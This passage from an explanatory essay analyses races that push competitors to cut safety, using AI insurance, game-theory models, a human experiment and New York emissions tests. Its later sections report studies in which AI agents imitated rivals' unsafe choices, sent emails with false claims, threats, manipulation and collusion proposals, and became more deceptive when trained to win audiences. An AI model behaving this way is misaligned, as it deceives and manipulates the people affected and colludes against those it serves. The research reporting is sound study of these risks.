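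In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most affected businesses hadn't checked their cover. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

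An insurance exclusion doesn't always make a developer less careful, because a rich developer without insurance has to pay for its own accidents and so has good reason to avoid them. The losses fall on the victims of developers that can't pay, and on businesses that discover too late that their policies don't cover their use of AI.

The gap is widest for the largest accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen by then, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. As Sellers notes, the company's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is a three-hundredth of the cost of the accident in the example.

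*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the leading developers insure each other through a nonprofit that they own, as American nuclear operators do. The nonprofit could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. If an accident bankrupted one developer, the others would pay what it still owed. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other's precautions, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But they may not want competitors inspecting them, because they have secrets to protect.

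### Catastrophes that also ruin the company

Some people expect AI accidents far worse than a developer's bankruptcy, including ones that would kill the people who built the system. In the standard economic example, a polluter harms its neighbours and stays in business, but an AI developer's executives would die in a disaster that killed everyone. They would therefore bear part of the harm themselves, and bankruptcy could not limit that part.

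The part of the harm that falls on the person deciding may still be far too small to deter them. Suppose an early release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the world's eight billion or so people. The expected toll is eight million deaths, but the executive who decides takes on a smaller personal risk than many climbers accept on Everest. Someone who cared only about their own survival might take that risk for a large enough prize.

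When a disaster would ruin both companies in a race, each has a reason to care about the other's precautions. Suppose each company's owners would value their own losses in such a disaster, including their lives, at $70 billion. Each company's haste adds one percentage point to the risk, and waiting costs a company $1 billion. A company that waits alone reduces its owners' expected losses by $0.7 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. If both wait, the risk falls by about two points, and the expected losses of each company's owners fall by about $1.4 billion. Each company would therefore support a rule that made both wait, but would still hurry without one.

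## A model of why each competitor cuts safety

In the examples so far, companies could only hurry or wait, and the risk of each choice was an invented number. In a formal model, competitors can choose any amount of precaution, and the resulting risk can be calculated. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind for AI, and much of the later work extends it or drops one of its assumptions.

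### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

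Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, A wins by 0.7 to 0.4 and the disaster risk is 20%. If B cuts its safety to 0.4, its score rises to 0.8, so B wins and the risk rises to 60%.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity in this sense can come from ordinary business as well as hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that enmity between firms may be low simply because being first isn't worth much.

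The higher the maximum capability *µ*, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. That gain is small when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but when they range from 0 to 0.5 it is larger than any possible difference in skill.

### Why everyone cuts a little more

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level *s*. To find *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at *s*.

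The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*. This doesn't depend on the number of teams, because with more rivals a close finish is more likely but any particular team is less likely to be in it. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × *es*/*µ*.

The cut also makes a win riskier. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

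If the gain is larger than the cost, every team cuts. They stop when the two are equal:

*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams simply choose total safety.

Suppose five teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 all start at total safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. This adds 0.005 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.002, so it makes the cut, and so do the others. As they continue, winning becomes worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. At *s* = 0.4, the gain from another cut has also fallen to 0.002, so no team wants to cut further, but the disaster risk is already 60%. With two teams, the first cut would have subtracted 0.005, the same as the gain, and both would have stayed at total safety.

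Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has less reason to think its own precautions will matter. A team in a field of five expects to lose four times out of five, and its precautions protect nobody when it loses.

The teams would also cut safety if there were no outsiders to bear the harm. In the two-firm example, rushing was worthwhile only because other people bore most of the harm. Here a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, but at *e* = 1 a team that loses the race also gets nothing, so teams will accept a good deal of risk to avoid losing.

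### Why knowing more can hurt

Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

At *e* = 1 this is *x*/*n*, and the problem is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction. A bidder who values a painting at *x* bids somewhat less than *x* so that winning leaves a gain. A team's score corresponds to the bid, and its safety corresponds to the gain. More bidders push bids up, so more teams in the race leave less safety.

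In this version, the most capable team always wins. With *µ* = 2 and two teams, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the disaster risk is 33%. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 5/3, its safety averages 1/3, and the risk is 67%.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the best team's lead over the second-best, Δ, matters. The leader wants the highest safety level *s* at which it won't be overtaken. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, which is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is more than the (1 − *e*)*s* it gets by losing. The leader is therefore secure as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so it chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one that is 1 point ahead runs none.

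The formulas give these disaster risks at *e* = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

In every column, the outcome is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities. When they do know, weak teams cut safety more than strong ones because they have more ground to make up. This narrows the gaps between scores, so a small cut overtakes more rivals than before, and strong teams are tempted to cut safety as well.

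Learning the rivals' capabilities does harm for a different reason. With two teams and *µ* = 2, the leader's advantage averages 2/3, which is also the winner's average safety when teams know only their own capability. But a leader that knows it is 1.5 ahead can use only 1 point of that lead, because safety stops at 1. The unused 0.5 can't offset the races in which the lead is only 0.1, so the winner's average safety falls from 67% to 58%. With five teams, leads above one point are rare, so the two averages are almost equal.

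The difference is largest when skill matters a lot. If teams know only their own capabilities, a dangerous race requires every team to be weak, because any strong team will win and take care. If teams know everyone's capabilities, a dangerous race requires only that the best two be close in capability. This is much more common, so the risk at *µ* = 10 is 9.7% when teams know everyone's capabilities and 1.3% when they know only their own.

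This also explains why, in the second row of the table, going from two teams to five reduces the risk at *µ* = 10. With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the more useful policy, because splitting them would help only in special cases.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With five teams and *µ* = 2, halving *e* to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% when teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to about 45% when they know only their own or also each other's. Lowering enmity can also change which kind of knowledge is more dangerous. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk if they know only their own capabilities and 67% if they also know each other's.

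Bova and colleagues show that sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. If all the firms promise to give half the winner's profits to good causes, and value money given away at 60% of money they keep, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as 0.625. With five firms that know everyone's capabilities and *µ* = 2, the risk falls from 67% to 52%.

### When the best team doesn't always win

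In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one that lets chance affect the outcome. Two states race to develop a dangerous technology, and a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in score raises a state's chance of winning. That chance follows the contest formula used earlier for companies, with the lead multiplied by *m*. The race is a lottery at *m* = 0, and the result approaches the 2013 model as *m* grows without limit.

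Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win. It also changes the effect of information. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing the rival's capability increases the risk only if *m* is above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. In less decisive races, this knowledge makes the race safer, because states that see a wide gap cut fewer corners, while states that can't see it keep cutting them in case the race is close. Knowing neither side's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

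They illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American intelligence believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a real and narrow lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and provoked no race.

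These cases fit the model but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, and South Africa's neighbours might not have raced even if they had known. In the missile build-up, states also produced more weapons, which isn't the same as skipping precautions on a new technology.

Their account of the atomic bomb comes closer to the choice in the model. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build one. Funding rose sharply, and the Americans eventually went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive, and therefore more dangerous, as uncertainty about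 the technology fell. War with Germany is an obvious alternative explanation for much of the hurry.

AI companies publish benchmark scores, which show that the leaders are nearly level. In the 2013 model, rivals cut safety most when they know this about each other. How much they do so in practice depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as much AI progress is. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers after starting behind, so a small technical lead doesn't settle the commercial race for good.

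### Racing for something with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides a stock of resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a fixed capability and let it trade score for safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety slows the firm down but makes "doom", an existential catastrophe, less likely.

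If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. As in the 2013 model, each firm has more rivals to beat, and its own safety work is less likely to determine the outcome.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result without dividing up a fixed pool. In its model, each lab brings its own computing power and takes account of only part of the danger its speed adds for everyone. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the estimates are only as reliable as that guess. The rise in risk with more labs is more informative than the exact percentages. In another version, where every extra lab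 adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose with each lab added, up to the five in the calculation.

More surprisingly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes it.

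An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom is worth −200 to each firm, and the chance of doom is 40%. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20, and the loser can expect −80. Both would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rival continues is certain to lose, so it can expect −80. If it stays in, it has an even chance of being the winner or the loser, so it can expect an average of −50. Staying in is still better if the firm's presence raises the chance of doom to 45%, because the average is then −62.5.

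*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a problem of when to invest and reaches much the same result. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms rush into a losing investment.

This would explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita draws this conclusion, and says firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure on each of them. The same behaviour also has less flattering explanations, such as executives exaggerating the danger to advertise their product, and we can't use the model to determine which explanation is right.

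### Fewer firms, fewer resources or a public competitor

Because crowding causes much of the trouble in this model, mergers can make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Their result goes against the usual presumption in competition law that customers gain when more firms compete. Both can be true if competition lowers prices for customers and raises the risk for everybody.

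Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, are harder to judge because their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, so a cap would delay it. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can also reduce the risk of doom, given that somebody reaches AGI, because firms put some of those resources into safety. A cap would then make AGI more dangerous. Above the critical number, a cap would make it safer. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for safety as well as new capabilities.

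A regulator would have to know which side of the critical number the industry is on. That depends on how much the firms think they would gain from AGI and how much they fear doom, and both are hard to observe. Firms would also have an incentive to claim that more computing power improves safety in their market.

A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety first. An additional competitor normally makes things worse in this model, but a cautious one may win, and its presence can make private firms more careful. This benefit depends on the project staying cautious. A government that feared losing to another country would have its own reason to hurry, and its project would then have the usual effect of an additional competitor.

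### Changing the assumptions

The 2013 model describes a single race in which the first to finish takes the prize. AI companies instead release new systems every few months, and the company that comes second still sells a great deal. For ordinary commercial competition, *e* is therefore probably well below 1, which makes the model's more alarming numbers too high. Those numbers would fit better if one system could improve itself so quickly that nobody else caught up.

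Teams in the model also choose their safety once, and can't respond to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is large, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

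That seems to contradict the finding that firms will race towards something they expect to hurt them. The disagreement is about how a rival responds when one firm stops. In the invented example above, the rival carried on, so stopping achieved nothing. Stopping is worth far more if the rival would stop too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a certain point, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and have no reason to continue alone. But both may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

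So it matters what firms learn about each other. A firm can be pushed to cut safety when it learns that a rival is close behind, but seeing that a rival has stopped can give it a reason to stop too. But when firms trust each other only moderately, being able to detect sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Game theorists have also studied races in which the same firms compete repeatedly, or copy whichever rival did best.

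Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down, and always at the same rate. If total safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a full one, the effect would be the same as doubling *µ*. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. By this calculation, engineers who halve the slowdown from precautions would reduce the risk as much as diplomats who halve the enmity between teams.

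But firms may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Both assumptions make the race look safer than it may be. Losing teams build powerful systems too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count towards total safety, so each side relies partly on the other's care. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, counting the loser's precautions as much as the winner's raises the risk from 0% to 50%.

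If other people bear part of the harm, a winner may keep some of the prize even after a disaster. Suppose it keeps a fifth, and that once again only the winner's precautions count. Cutting safety then hurts the winner less, and winning is worth more because even a disastrous win leaves it with part of the prize. In equilibrium, *s* falls from 1 to 0.75, so two teams that would have taken every precaution now run a 25% risk of disaster.

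## How corner-cutting spreads among competitors

A race starts only if firms respond to a rival's haste by hurrying too. A firm may see a competitor gain from a shortcut and imitate it. But corner-cutting can also spread by selection, without any firm changing its behaviour. In the two-firm example, a careful firm with a hasty rival got 20 while the rival got 75. The careful firm can stay careful on principle, but it then has less money for staff and computing power than its rival, and over time more of the industry's work happens at hasty firms.

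Suppose careful and careless firms each start with half of an industry's sales. The careful ones grow by 20% a year and the careless ones by 50%. After five years the careless firms have about 75% of sales, although no firm has lowered its standards.

Accidents can offset the careless firms' faster growth. If a fifth of these firms collapsed every year after accidents, the two groups would grow equally fast. But an accident slows a firm's growth only if it damages the firm itself, no matter how many other people it hurts.

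The two processes call for different remedies. A firm that cuts corners because it thinks its rivals do might stop if it could see them being careful. Selection doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so stopping it requires making carelessness less profitable.

### A model of copying

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to model how behaviour spreads when players imitate those who succeed. Two teams race to complete *W* rounds of development. A safe team pays a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* above 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the teams share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize *B*, which teams split if they finish together.

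A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The chance is *p* if it always skips them, and proportionally lower if it skips them only some of the time.

These races take place within a population of 100 teams. Now and then a team compares its average payoff with another team's and may copy that team's behaviour. The chance of copying follows the contest formula used earlier, with the difference in payoffs in place of the lead. In the main example, the chance is 73% if the other team earns 10 more and 27% if it earns 10 less. Better-paid behaviour therefore tends to spread, although teams sometimes copy behaviour that pays less.

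The main example has *s* = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so the market, worth only 4 per round, hardly matters. Leaving it out gives these average payoffs per round:

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe |
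| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

Two unsafe teams finish sooner than two safe ones, so each earns 75 per round instead of 50 if it avoids disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, each unsafe team earns 75(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 50 when *p* is above one third. More generally, if unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones, teams do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

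In this model, the behaviour that earns more in an evenly split population is more likely to take over. In that population, safe teams average 25 and unsafe teams average 112.5(1 − *p*), so safety spreads only when *p* is above 78%. The general condition is *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though every team would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. At 60% the race is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but at 70% a team facing a safe rival would earn less by cutting corners (45 instead of 50). Unsafe play still spreads at 70% because a safe team that meets an unsafe one earns nothing. Unlike in the two-firm example, trust could help in this case, because a team that expected only safe rivals would have no reason to cut corners.

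The model also includes conditionally safe teams, which start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race they retaliate too late, because the unsafe team gets ahead in the first round, stays ahead and takes the whole prize.

Catching unsafe teams also helps little if they lose only that round's sales. The thresholds stay the same even with a 50% chance of being caught in each round, because being caught doesn't reduce the prize.

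With five teams instead of two, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 78% to 94%, while the bottom stays at 33%. One unsafe team can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

### Where forcing safety would do harm

When the risk is below 33%, unsafe play spreads and also leaves everyone in the race better off. At a 20% risk, a rule that forced both teams to be safe would cut each team's average payoff from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and warn against regulating it.

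In very long races, teams can be too careful. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the ordinary market. If that market is worth 4 per round and safety costs 1, two safe teams earn 1 each per round. If an unsafe team has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, safe play spreads whatever the risk of disaster, *p*. Yet two unsafe teams would average 1.5(1 − *p*) each, which is more than 1 if *p* is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

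They also find excessive caution without any monitoring, at risks between 25% and 50%. That result depends on a questionable assumption in their formulas that a team that cuts corners only in retaliation runs no risk of disaster. If that team ran the same risk as its rival, this range would disappear.

A bigger problem for applying the model to AI is that it measures harm only as lower payoffs for the teams. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one team's disaster hurts its rival, but neither version includes losses to people outside the race. If outsiders also lost half the value of the prize in each disaster in the short race, safe play would be better overall at any risk above 17%, instead of 33%. If they lost five times the prize, the threshold would be 3%. A race that is in the innovation zone when only the competitors' payoffs are counted may therefore be in the dilemma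 zone when outsiders' losses are included.

### An experiment with 172 pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices, earnings and progress.

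The payments for each round came from the same formula as in the model:

| Your choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only the winner then risked losing everything earned in the game. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone in the 60% group who won after playing unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The loser kept the round payments.

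Two players who were always safe would expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would expect 61 each in the 10% risk group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would be related to how often they played unsafe. But participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group played unsafe 64% of the time, and its difference from the other groups was only just statistically significant.

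In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 172 pairs, players were more likely to play unsafe in the round after their rival did. The coefficient was 0.607, meaning the odds were about 1.8 times as high as after a safe move. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

This looks like imitation, but the estimate is somewhat uncertain. In the type of model the researchers planned in advance, the coefficient was 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model allows for lasting differences between pairs, so part of the larger figure may come from pairs in which both players were bolder throughout. The experimenters also didn't control the rival's moves, which they would have to do to show that one player's choice caused the other's.

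The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

All the participants had a competitor, so the experiment can't show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. It also leaves out the harm to others that makes AI races a public concern, since players who chose unsafe development endangered only their own winnings. The experiment therefore can't show how people would act when strangers bear the harm. They might cut more corners because they risk less themselves, or fewer because many people dislike hurting others even when they gain from it.

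The game also differs from AI development because its losers run no risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player can do well by staying half a step behind an unsafe rival and collecting the round payments while the rival faces the danger. An AI company that finishes second can still cause an accident of its own or suffer from the winner's.

### The same race with language models

Companies increasingly let AI agents make decisions for them, so it also matters how AI models respond to a rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human participants. They also measured how much a player's next choice could be predicted from the rival's last move, as opposed to the size of the lead, the risk level, the round and the player's own last move:

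| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Share of prediction due to rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly but responded little to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival about as much as people did but was far more careful overall. Claude Opus 5 cut corners in 33% of the early rounds, and its choices depended almost entirely on the risk level. It nearly always cut corners when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when the risk was high. So whether an AI model imitates a hasty competitor depends on the model.

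When the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. A firm may therefore influence its AI agents' caution far more than the competition does.

The models may not have understood the game, though. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. A model like that can produce a plausible series of moves without taking the risk into account.

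Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found signs that competing AI agents copy each other's misconduct. They studied 20 simulations in which agents ran rival vending-machine businesses for a year and could email each other. Across 13 models, 12.6% of the 2,583 emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude, although nobody had told the agents to behave this way. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a similar reply by 1.65, and running low on stock multiplied the odds of sending one by 1.58.

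These are associations, like the effect in the human experiment, and the reply might have been dishonest anyway. But they suggest that an agent's standards can slip both because a rival's have slipped and because its own business is in trouble.

### Training models to win

Selection can also happen inside a single AI model while a company trains it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

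If exaggeration wins slightly more often, the model trains on more examples of it, though nobody in this process decides to deceive or copies a rival who does.

El and Zou's headline figures are striking. They report 6.3% more sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 4.9% more votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the sales and election figures combine gains from one training run with harms from another. The table pairs the results properly, using the text-feedback runs:

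| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
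| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The 188.6% rise is from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, which is serious for a company that publishes millions of posts but less dramatic than it sounds. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning didn't always require more falsehood.

El and Zou repeated the training with a simulated audience described by age, income and education instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training therefore seems to increase misrepresentation and populism in general, but it seems doubtful that it does the same for disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

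The sales gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. Real customers might still punish false claims after using the product. The simulated audience only read the pitch, so, like Akerlof's used-car buyers, it could not judge the product's quality before choosing.

Whether selection rewards bad behaviour depends on what the behaviour earns. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), AI agents chose memes in a simulated market that sometimes removed harmful ones, at a cost to the agent that had picked them. The agents knew the risk, and the most harmful choice always had the lower expected return. Agents that behaved more ethically tended to earn more (a moderate correlation of 0.37), so a market like this would gradually favour them.

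Under economic pressure, agents chose harmful memes anyway and acknowledged the harm less often. The models rated 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them in isolation, but acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes under market pressure.

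## Evidence from other industries and from science

Researchers can set the payoffs in models and laboratory games, but not in real industries, where markets with many rivals also differ from markets with few in many other ways. The most convincing studies therefore use a comparison group that works under the same conditions but has no customers or prizes to lose.

### Car inspections in New York

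New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the years studied, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the harm from the exhaust falls on other people.

A satisfied driver is worth far more to a garage than the test fee. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charge for such work is gross margin. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

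In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. About 93% of cars passed. After allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, they found that every extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase is equivalent to more than one in every hundred failures becoming a pass. The first rival had about three times that average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

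The stations included 442 that tested only fleet vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell as the number of nearby stations rose, which suggests that the opposite pattern at other stations isn't explained by drivers in busy areas looking after their cars better.

The car's age also mattered. A mechanic can erase stored fault codes just before a test, but the car's computer then needs many miles of driving to finish checking its systems. New York let cars from 1996–2000 take the test with two of those checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one, so faulty older cars were easier to pass. Each nearby rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 points and had essentially no effect on the newer cars' rate.

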